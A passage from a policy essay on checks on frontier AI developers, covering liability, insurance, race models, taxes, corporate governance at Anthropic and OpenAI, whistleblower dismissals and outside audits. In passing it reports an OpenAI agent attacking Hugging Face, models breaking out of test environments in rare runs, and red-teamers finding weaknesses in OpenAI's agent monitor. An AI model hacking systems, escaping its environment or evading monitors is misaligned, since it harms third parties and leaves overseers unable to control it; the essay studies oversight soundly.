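American law makes awards like this difficult. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, a condition Weil wants to drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In the example they would be 91 times. The Court also ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil's damages would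 charge for the risk to those people rather than punish harm to them, but a company would surely challenge that distinction in court.

The evidence is a harder problem than the law. If the chance that the failure becomes a disaster is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the right extra payment falls from $9.1 billion to $0.9 billion. A jury would have to choose between such figures after hearing experts on both sides testify about a disaster that did not happen. Companies would also have a stronger reason to hide small accidents.

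Weil's proposal makes a company pay before a disaster only if smaller accidents come first, someone notices them and the victims sue. Hugging Face, the best-known victim so far, did not ask OpenAI for damages. Still, many failures that could cause a catastrophe probably cause smaller accidents more often, and in those cases the proposal would charge the company while it can still pay.

### When insurers reduce risk

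The usual remedy for judgment-proof companies is to make them buy insurance. This can make accidents more likely, because an insured company has less reason to avoid them. Trout's paper examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, charge safer customers less, inspect customers' operations, and refuse to cover those who ignore safety rules. Some have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws, as American car insurers did over airbags.

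Insurers do this best when they specialise in one industry and have little competition. In a crowded market, an insurer that teaches a customer to be safer may lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Trout also favours mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, because the customers benefit directly from fewer accidents. Insurers do badly with harms that are spread thinly over many victims or hard to trace to anyone.

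Insurers also do badly with dangers they have not imagined. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge, and they then faced $32.5 billion in claims. During COVID-19, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for pandemics, but companies that insured businesses against closure lost heavily because they had not expected long lockdowns. People have already imagined AI catastrophes, but ordinary policies almost always exclude losses from war, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, so businesses have little cover against the worst AI accidents.

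Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which he took as the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were doubtful cases based on their finances in mid-2025, though Anthropic's value has since grown so much that it could probably pay now. The result surprised Trout, whose earlier work had treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem. He now puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that helps competitors as much as the company that pays for it.

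However, $20 billion is only a fiftieth of the cost of the disaster in the spending example. A company that could easily pay $20 billion could still be judgment-proof against a disaster of that size. Trout's finding therefore applies to accidents that insurers could cover, and Shavell's problem remains for anything much larger.

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer only if governments design a requirement carefully. A broad rule that made many companies carry about $100 million of cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and wait for claims before working out what to charge. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout prefers a narrow rule that makes a few leading developers buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from an outside insurer. From conversations with insurers, he expects the market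 to fail well below that amount. Governments would then have to push the developers into forming a mutual, or force insurers to share the risk in a pool.

Insurers told Trout that even a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which a leading developer could afford. The premium alone would do little to change the company's decisions. The benefit would have to come from an insurer that employed experts, inspected the company's work and set conditions.

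Like the developer's losses, that insurer's losses would be limited. If it could lose at most $2 billion, it would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $2 billion or $1,000 billion. Trout argues that precautions against severe accidents also reduce the risk of even worse ones. This is plausible when the cause is weak security or poor testing, but less so when the danger appears only in more capable models.

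A mutual might not be independent, since the developers would own the body that inspects them. Each would have reason to demand care from its rivals, because it would help pay for their accidents, much as Madison hoped that ambition would counteract ambition. But all of them would also want easy conditions and low premiums. An outside insurer that can refuse cover is more independent, and if the law requires cover, its refusal stops the company. Trout does not want a lack of insurance to halt AI development. If a government pool had to accept every developer, it could charge a reckless one higher premiums but could not stop it.

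Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he says it did not pay for the research. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied insurance against hacking, doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout agrees this will be hard but replies that a premium based on a company's size and type of business would at least discourage the riskiest activities. However, a company would save little on such a crude premium by being careful.

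### What nuclear power shows

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for compulsory insurance against a catastrophe. American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable cover, which insurers would not sell. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators carry insurance, directed claims to them and capped their liability. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the cover.

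The pool employs nuclear engineers to inspect power stations and charges more for those they rate as less safe. A 1981 study calculated from its premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found that the insurers were closer. This is good evidence that outsiders with money at stake can judge a rare danger better than official experts.

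The insurance covers only part of the cost of a large nuclear disaster. Each American site carries $500 million of cover, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide how to handle any further losses. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at nearly $190 billion. Japanese law had set no limit on the operator's liability, but the state still had to rescue the company so that it could pay.

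Trout thinks a high cap on liability would do little harm, because companies stop adding precautions once their possible loss is large enough. In the spending example, however, raising the company's exposure from $300 billion to $1 trillion more than doubles what it spends on safety. The nuclear record cannot show what insurance alone would achieve, because American reactors have always also needed a government licence.

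The shared payments may be the part of the nuclear liability system that is most useful for AI. An operator whose reactors are safe still pays if another operator's reactor melts down, so it has a financial reason to watch the rest of the industry. If AI developers owed similar payments, each would have a reason to object when a rival cut its safety tests.

### A catastrophe that rivals share

Liability can fail even when a company or country would suffer enormously from a disaster. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two states, chiefly with the United States and China in mind, to release the first AI system that can do everything a human mind can. If the winner takes the whole prize, the two sides' expected results are:

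release first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

let the rival release = −(1 − π)D

π is the chance that the system is safe, V is the value of the prize, D is the loss each side would suffer in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of release. The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them.

Suppose the prize is worth $500 billion, release costs $50 billion and the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. The table shows the expected results in billions of dollars.

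| Cost of a catastrophe to each side | Release first | Let the rival release | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | −100 | 400 |
| 10,000 | −600 | −1,000 | 400 |
| 20,000 | −1,600 | −2,000 | 400 |

Going first is always $400 billion better than letting the rival go first, even when it is a terrible bet. Tan calls the range where this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Fear of a disaster can also speed up the race. If each side believes its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 85 percent, the advantage of going first rises to $900 billion for a catastrophe that would cost $10,000 billion.

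This assumes that the rival will release its system anyway. If both held back, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing $600 billion. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a large enough danger makes both sides hold back, provided they choose before the race is under way. So Tan's result explains why players who have given up on cooperation may keep racing, but it does not show that cooperation is impossible. His model also includes only the two players, while AI companies would put many other people at risk too.

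Tan proposes imposing a cost only on whoever releases first. Before release, the player would place a large sum with an independent custodian, and would lose it if it released the system without a safety certificate. Unlike a court award, the money would be set aside in advance. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice the loss that a catastrophe would cause each player to make the race as cautious as their joint interest requires, which is $20,000 billion in the table's middle row. He accepts that nobody could post so much but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

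The deposit may not need to be nearly so large. In Tan's text, the player loses it after any uncertified release, but in his equation, the player loses it only if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the deposit would have to exceed $4,000 billion to remove the advantage of going first. If the player were certain to lose the deposit after an uncertified release, $400 billion would be enough. The penalty would only have to match the gain from breaking the rule, so nobody would need to know the cost of a catastrophe to set it.

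If a deposit worked this well, no sensible company would release a model without the certificate, so whoever issues the certificate would in effect decide which models are released. The deposit would become a way to enforce a system of permission. It would also need an authority that could take the money. Such an authority exists for companies within one country, but not for the United States and China.

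### Taxes on a rare event

A tax does not require a victim, a lawsuit or proof of who caused the harm. Faivre and Cen write that a company can respond to a tax by doing less of the taxed activity, switching to something less harmful, or raising its prices, which may lead customers to buy less. The tax must fall on something that officials can measure and the company can reduce. Electricity use meets both conditions, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

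Finding the right thing to tax is much harder when the harm is a catastrophe. A tax on the text that models produce for customers would not cover the training of new models. A tax on computing power would cover training, but would charge careful and careless developers the same. In the spending example, a flat tax on releasing the model, however high, would either leave the company's safety spending at zero or make the company give up the release. To reward care, the government would have to tax safer models less, so it would need a way to measure their safety.

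A Pigouvian tax equals the expected harm to others, so setting it correctly requires an accurate estimate of the risk. For common harms, officials can start with a guess and correct it as accident data come in. But a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has about a 90 percent chance of not happening in a century, so experience would rarely show that the tax was too low.

Faivre and Cen call the chance and size of such harms inherently speculative. They also discuss the objection that companies may treat a tax as a fee and carry on. They see this as partly a strength, since a ban may be too drastic, and note that the tax raises money either way. That is a good answer for water and electricity use, but money is a poor substitute for preventing irreversible harm.

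Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied how fast different parts of the economy should adopt a technology whose dangers people are still discovering. They found that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as people learn more. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that ignore part of the damage don't adopt it at the best pace. One tax rate for the whole economy helps but is generally not enough, and restricting the riskiest uses can work better.

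Suppose, for example, that each use of a model in offices earns $10 and causes $1 of expected harm, while each use in power grids earns $12 and causes $20 of expected harm. The model should be used in offices but not in grids. A uniform tax would have to exceed $12 per use to end its use in grids, but any tax above $10 would also end its use in offices. Banning the model from power grids and taxing each use elsewhere at $1 solves the problem. The government could instead tax each use in grids at $20, but it would need a fairly accurate estimate of the harm. To restrict that use for a few years, it only needs to know that the harm is probably larger than the benefit.

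Restrictions on use also have limits. A rule about where businesses may use a model would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Victims can claim even if they never bought the product. They must still show that it was defective, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when the technology makes one too difficult to prove.

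Only individuals can claim under the directive, however, and only for death, injury, damage to their property, or the loss of data they do not use for work. Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of its clean-up, and neither could the Australian government. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a careless developer or user of AI had caused harm. It abandoned the proposal in 2025 after member states failed to agree.

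In the United States, victims rely mostly on state law that judges developed long before AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict. The boy had used the chatbot himself, and people who never used the AI that harmed them may find it harder to win compensation. American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the victim has lost only money. A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the system acted on its own.

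Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters, so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. Neither the European directive nor the American cases achieve this, because a company can still lose no more than it owns and neither system requires frontier developers to insure against a catastrophe.

Courts do well on some of the four questions for any check. Judges do not depend on AI companies for their jobs, and they can make a company hand over internal documents that no outsider would otherwise see. Their weakness is that they act late, as in the case of the confectioner's noise. The public interest group that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack did not ask the court to stop the company's agents from hacking again until two months after the attack.

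## Checks inside the company: boards, trusts and staff who speak up

A company's board has better information and more power than almost any outsider, and it can act earlier. Its directors can ask for any document, question any manager and dismiss the chief executive. They can stop a risky release the day before it happens, whereas a court has to wait until somebody sues. But a board is less independent, because the stockholders who would profit from the release usually choose the directors.

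### What directors owe, and to whom

Most large American companies register in Delaware, where directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Judges there seldom second-guess an honest and informed business decision, so directors can spend heavily on safety if they think it will pay off for the company in the long run. They have more trouble defending the spending if they admit that it won't. In the earlier spending example, the safety budget that was best for society left the company $2.8 billion worse off. The directors could defend that budget as a way to protect the company's reputation, but not if their only reason was to benefit people outside the company.

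Stockholders can sue directors for neglecting safety. After two crashes of the 737 Max, Boeing's stockholders accused its directors of having no regular way to oversee the safety of its aircraft. A Delaware judge let the case go ahead in 2021, and the directors' insurers settled it for $237.5 million. The money went to Boeing because the suit was about harm to the company, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

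A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Anthropic is one, and its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance that purpose, the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct.

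Directors of such a company could openly choose the safety budget that is best for society, but hardly anyone could make them do it. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, and in a listed company they must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The directors win if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and chose something a sensible person could approve. A charity could buy enough shares to sue, but it would struggle to win. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the legal form lets directors consider the public interest without making them accountable to the public, and created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap.

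### How Anthropic's Trust works

The Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five, and the trustees now elect their own successors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped to design the Trust, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments, and each serves a one-year term. These terms are far shorter than the permanent tenure Madison wanted for judges, but a trustee who wants another one depends on the other trustees rather than the company for reelection.

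The Trust's power comes from a special share, called Class T, which carries no economic rights but lets the trustees elect directors. At first they could choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and this was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, reports that by October 2026 the board had seven seats and the Trust had the right to fill four. The trustees had filled three, choosing Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fourth had been empty since a director resigned in May.

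That vacancy could have changed the result of a close vote. Suppose the Trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the other three, who included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, wanted to release it. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie in favour of release unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have prevented the tie by filling the seat.

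The trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though Anthropic can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information. Anthropic must also warn them before certain major steps, and loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example.

The trustees cannot stop a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, and *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) reports that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. They would have to persuade their directors to act, or replace them with people who would overrule or dismiss him. This could work for a slow disagreement about the company's direction, but it is a poor way to stop a release that is only days away.

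Few of the people involved are specialists in AI safety. Anthropic describes one recent trustee, Ben Bernanke, as an economist who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. People like him are harder to intimidate than a young researcher and less likely to need a job in the industry, but they depend more on Anthropic's staff to explain test results.

### Who can overrule the trustees

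The best-known criticism of the arrangement is Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on AI Lab Watch. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time, but not how large it had to be. If the threshold were 75 percent, for instance, the Trust would be safe only while stockholders friendly to it held more than a quarter of the votes. Stein-Perlman worried that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to change the Trust. These investors might never need to vote, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers might avoid using them.

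A commenter replied that "powerless" was too strong, since Congress can override an American president's veto and nobody concludes that the president has no power. Stein-Perlman mainly objected to the secrecy, and he asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. He did not insist that the Trust should be supreme.

Anthropic had still not published the agreement by early October 2026, according to loops, who found nothing in the company's charter that let stockholders override the Trust and inferred that the agreement must contain the mechanism for doing so. The prospectus, filed later that month, gave much more detail about who would vote on what after the share sale.

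| Class of share | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
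| T | The Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, Stein-Perlman's fear about outside investors has become less serious. The strategic partners, who presumably include Amazon and Google, hold shares that carry no general vote unless they are sold to somebody else, and the founders can always outvote public investors. But the Trust is supposed to check those same founders, who have a large financial interest in the company. Each of the seven holds more than 240 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

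The Trust therefore protects Anthropic's mission from investors better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to gain control once enough founders have left.

The Trust has weakened another check. Because it controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The board also has a safety and risk committee, the kind of body that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for. Its members include Narasimhan and Liddell, whom the Trust chose as directors.

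### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they believed he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board, which belonged to a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, had the legal power to do this, but staff and investors opposed it. Microsoft had no direct say in the company's governance, despite having invested billions of dollars (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*).

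Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, which they could hardly do if the company collapsed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. One of the three, Ilya Sutskever, later said he regretted his part in the dismissal, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI продовжує трясти* (24tv.ua).

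The directors had the formal power to stop Altman and had used it in time, but they needed the company to keep working afterwards. Investors with no vote could offer the staff jobs elsewhere. The directors had also barely explained the dismissal, so employees who might have supported them had almost nothing to judge it by.

The board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later recalled that it had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that the board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concern about product safety, so the episode is an imperfect test of what happens when a board makes a safety decision.

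People still disagree about whether the dismissal was bound to fail. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's article, one commenter noted that for much of that week the odds on prediction markets that Altman would soon return were below even, and took this as a sign that the dismissal would have stood in slightly different circumstances. Another replied that the traders may not have known how strong Altman's position was. The board would surely have had a better chance if it had prepared its reasons, chosen a credible successor and spoken to the staff first.

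Staff can also press for caution. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures on the 2026 petition for the government to pace AI development, and guessed that they came from 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier developers. That is a large number of people to criticise their own industry, but more than 90 percent of OpenAI's employees had supported Altman in 2023. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the petition asked for something different and signing it carried more career risk. Still, directors who want to stop a profitable release cannot count on the staff to take their side. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, employees who disliked what the Trust was doing could vote with the founders instead of threatening to resign.

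### What the nonprofit kept in 2025

OpenAI later tried to end the nonprofit's control of its business. It needed the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated, because their job includes keeping charities' assets devoted to charity. In May 2025, after talks with both officials, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October, turning the business into a public benefit corporation.

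The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits, which is stricter than the balancing that Delaware law requires. The Foundation also kept a Safety and Security Committee, which has the clearest veto among the internal checks at frontier developers. The committee can order the company to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

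The committee's independence is less clear. At the time of the restructuring, every director of the Foundation also sat on the corporation's board, except the computer scientist Zico Kolter, the committee's chairman. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. If halting a release cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trustees don't face such a loss, but they can't halt a release.

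The committee would face the same sort of pressure as the board did in 2023, since OpenAI's staff and investors still gain when the company grows. But ordering a delay is a smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, so fewer people would leave over it.

The attorneys general can go to court if the OpenAI Foundation neglects its mission. The public has no such enforcer at Anthropic. Anthropic's Trust serves a purpose but is not a charity, and Morley and colleagues name the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders as the parties who can enforce it. A state official is much more independent of OpenAI than a stockholder is of Anthropic. But the attorneys general had the most influence in 2025, when OpenAI needed their approval. They see much less of its daily work, and a lawsuit would take longer than releasing a model.

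### Internal audit

A board relies mostly on managers for information, and internal auditors are meant to give it an independent source. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work at a frontier developer. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan, the board would approve it, and the auditors would report their findings directly to the board. Banks and listed companies have worked this way for decades. Outsiders test particular models at most AI developers, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether the company as a whole follows its own safety rules.

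Their auditors would work at three levels:

- **The model.** Auditors check whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid and whether safeguards hold up against attack. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs rare experts and soon goes out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards.
- **The systems around it.** Auditors check who can reach an unreleased model, what the company records and how it responds to incidents.
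- **Governance.** Auditors check who can approve a release, who can override an objection and whether bad news reaches the people in charge. This is the cheapest work, and its results last longest.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that the second and third levels deserve more attention than they get. OpenAI's engineers took two months to understand the unauthorised traffic, even though they already had records of it. An auditor could have tested in advance what happens after an engineer sees something odd.

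Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access, including to safety policies, staff interviews, logs and computer code. A developer may limit this access because each additional person who can reach a model's inner workings increases the risk of theft. Gomez and colleagues suggest a mixed team, in which the company's own auditors examine the most sensitive material and outside specialists see less. Annual audits alone would also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits.

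The auditors can warn the board but cannot stop anything, and the company pays them. Two American accounting scandals show why their independence and access to the board matter. Enron had handed much of its internal audit to Arthur Andersen, which also approved its accounts. At the telephone company WorldCom, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found $3.8 billion of false entries in 2002. The finance chief, her boss, asked her to delay. She went instead to the chairman of the board's audit committee, and the company made the fraud public within weeks. Her warning worked because she had direct access to the board and its members acted on what she told them.

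### Employees who speak up

Employees often know about a danger before any director or auditor does, but they depend on the company for their pay. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and had threatened that those who refused would lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised, and the company dropped the demand.

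American law only partly protects such employees. Federal law covers people at listed companies who report fraud against investors, but a dangerous AI model may involve no fraud. Senators introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI workers specifically. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

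Such an employee can go to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report. If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. The Act does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely report to.

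That omission became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the research group that examined the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him, without details or anything in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

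OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that the three fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. They claimed that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described, and they promised to go ahead with placing outside assessors in the company.

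A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but it can also use an accusation of leaking to get rid of a critic. OpenAI's statement gave no details that would let an outsider tell which happened here. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the dismissals a tragedy whether or not they were justified. He reports that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, though this is more evidence about OpenAI's reputation than about the dismissals. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had earlier written *Existential Risk and Growth*, over an alleged leak. He said a memo he had sent to the board about weak security was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied this.

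The dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, whatever the reason for them. If employees don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, it is safest to say very little, and the evaluator learns less. If the company and the evaluator agreed on a written rule about what staff may share, it would protect real secrets and make a false accusation harder. An employee can also resign and speak publicly. An Anthropic researcher who did so in September got the attention of lawmakers, but someone who has left can't see what the company does next.

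### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has tried a different design. Its Oversight Board, which the company funds but does not run, reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, argues that AI companies should set up similar bodies. It recommends funding that the company cannot take back, fixed terms that end early only for good cause, and published reasons for every decision. It finds that Anthropic's Trust falls short of those standards because its agreement is secret and its terms last only one year.

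The Board had issued more than 200 decisions by July 2026, each binding Meta on the post in question. It had also made more than 300 recommendations on wider policy, which Meta can reject. Yoshino and Lemos report that Meta adopted about 75 percent of these recommendations in whole or in part. The figure comes from the Board itself, and a small concession on a minor point counts the same as a full one on a major point.

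Meta's Oversight Board has been able to overrule the company about single posts, but it could not delay a major change to the company's rules. In 2023 the Board ruled that Meta must remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and it recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not shown that it had studied their effect on human rights.

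A similar body for AI would be quite independent and could make a company explain itself in public, but it would need to act faster and have much more power over releases. The Oversight Board normally takes up to 90 days to decide a case, but Meta can restore a deleted post at any time. On that schedule, a body that took up the Hugging Face attack on the day it ended in July might not have ruled until October.

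## Outside evaluators and auditors without legal powers

Specialists who already work with an AI developer can act much faster than a body like Meta's Oversight Board. The best known is METR, the nonprofit research group that examined the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research, Transluce and Redwood Research do similar work. They examine AI companies by agreement and can report what they find, but they have no legal right to see anything and cannot order a company to do anything.

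### Testing, auditing and investigating

Testing a model means giving it tasks and recording what it does. The tester needs access to the model, preferably with its safeguards switched off, because when a model refuses a task, the tester can't tell whether it could have done it. Seeing the reasoning the model writes before it acts also helps. METR published a summary of such a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model.

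Test results are hard to apply outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from the results. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem gets worse when many AI agents work together, because each added part brings more variation.

Tests also miss rare events. Anthropic searched its own test records and found that about one in 35,000 contained a break-in. If a model misbehaves that rarely, a tester who runs it 1,000 times has less than a 3 percent chance of seeing it happen. A 95 percent chance would take about 105,000 runs. The company may already have that many runs in its records, so an outsider could learn more from the records than from a new test.

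An auditor, who checks a company's conduct and claims against a stated standard, needs those records. She also needs internal documents and interviews with staff to find out who reads the records and what happens when somebody reports a problem. Some of METR's work comes close to this. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

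METR has also tested safeguards from the inside. In an exercise published in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to catch its own agents misbehaving. METR reports that the two found several new weaknesses, as testers had in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

After something goes wrong, an investigator works out what happened. She needs complete records from the time, access to the people involved, and freedom to follow the evidence. A company has the most reason to limit access then, because the findings could embarrass it or help someone sue.

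### A design for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a full system of private audits could look like. Auditors would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against outside standards. The paper argues that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and only experts can interpret them.

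The audits would cover four risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, not only its products, because a model can do harm before release, as an OpenAI model did to Hugging Face.

Audits can offer very different degrees of certainty, so the proposal grades them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

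| Level | What the auditor sees and relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information about the company as a whole, with less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems and procedures, with few assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
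| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that none of its agents left their test environments in the past three months. At AAL-1, the auditor might test one environment and read the company's summary of incidents. At AAL-2, she would read the incident records and question the engineers. At AAL-3, she might take her own sample of raw logs from every project. At AAL-4, she would also need proof that nobody had altered or deleted the logs, perhaps from records that the company's staff could not change.

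Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments relied on publicly available information and products. When developers shared more, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

Audit findings can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Each finding should therefore state the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, return after a major release or incident, and monitor the rest automatically.

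The proposal would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It is modeled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to oversee the auditors of public companies.

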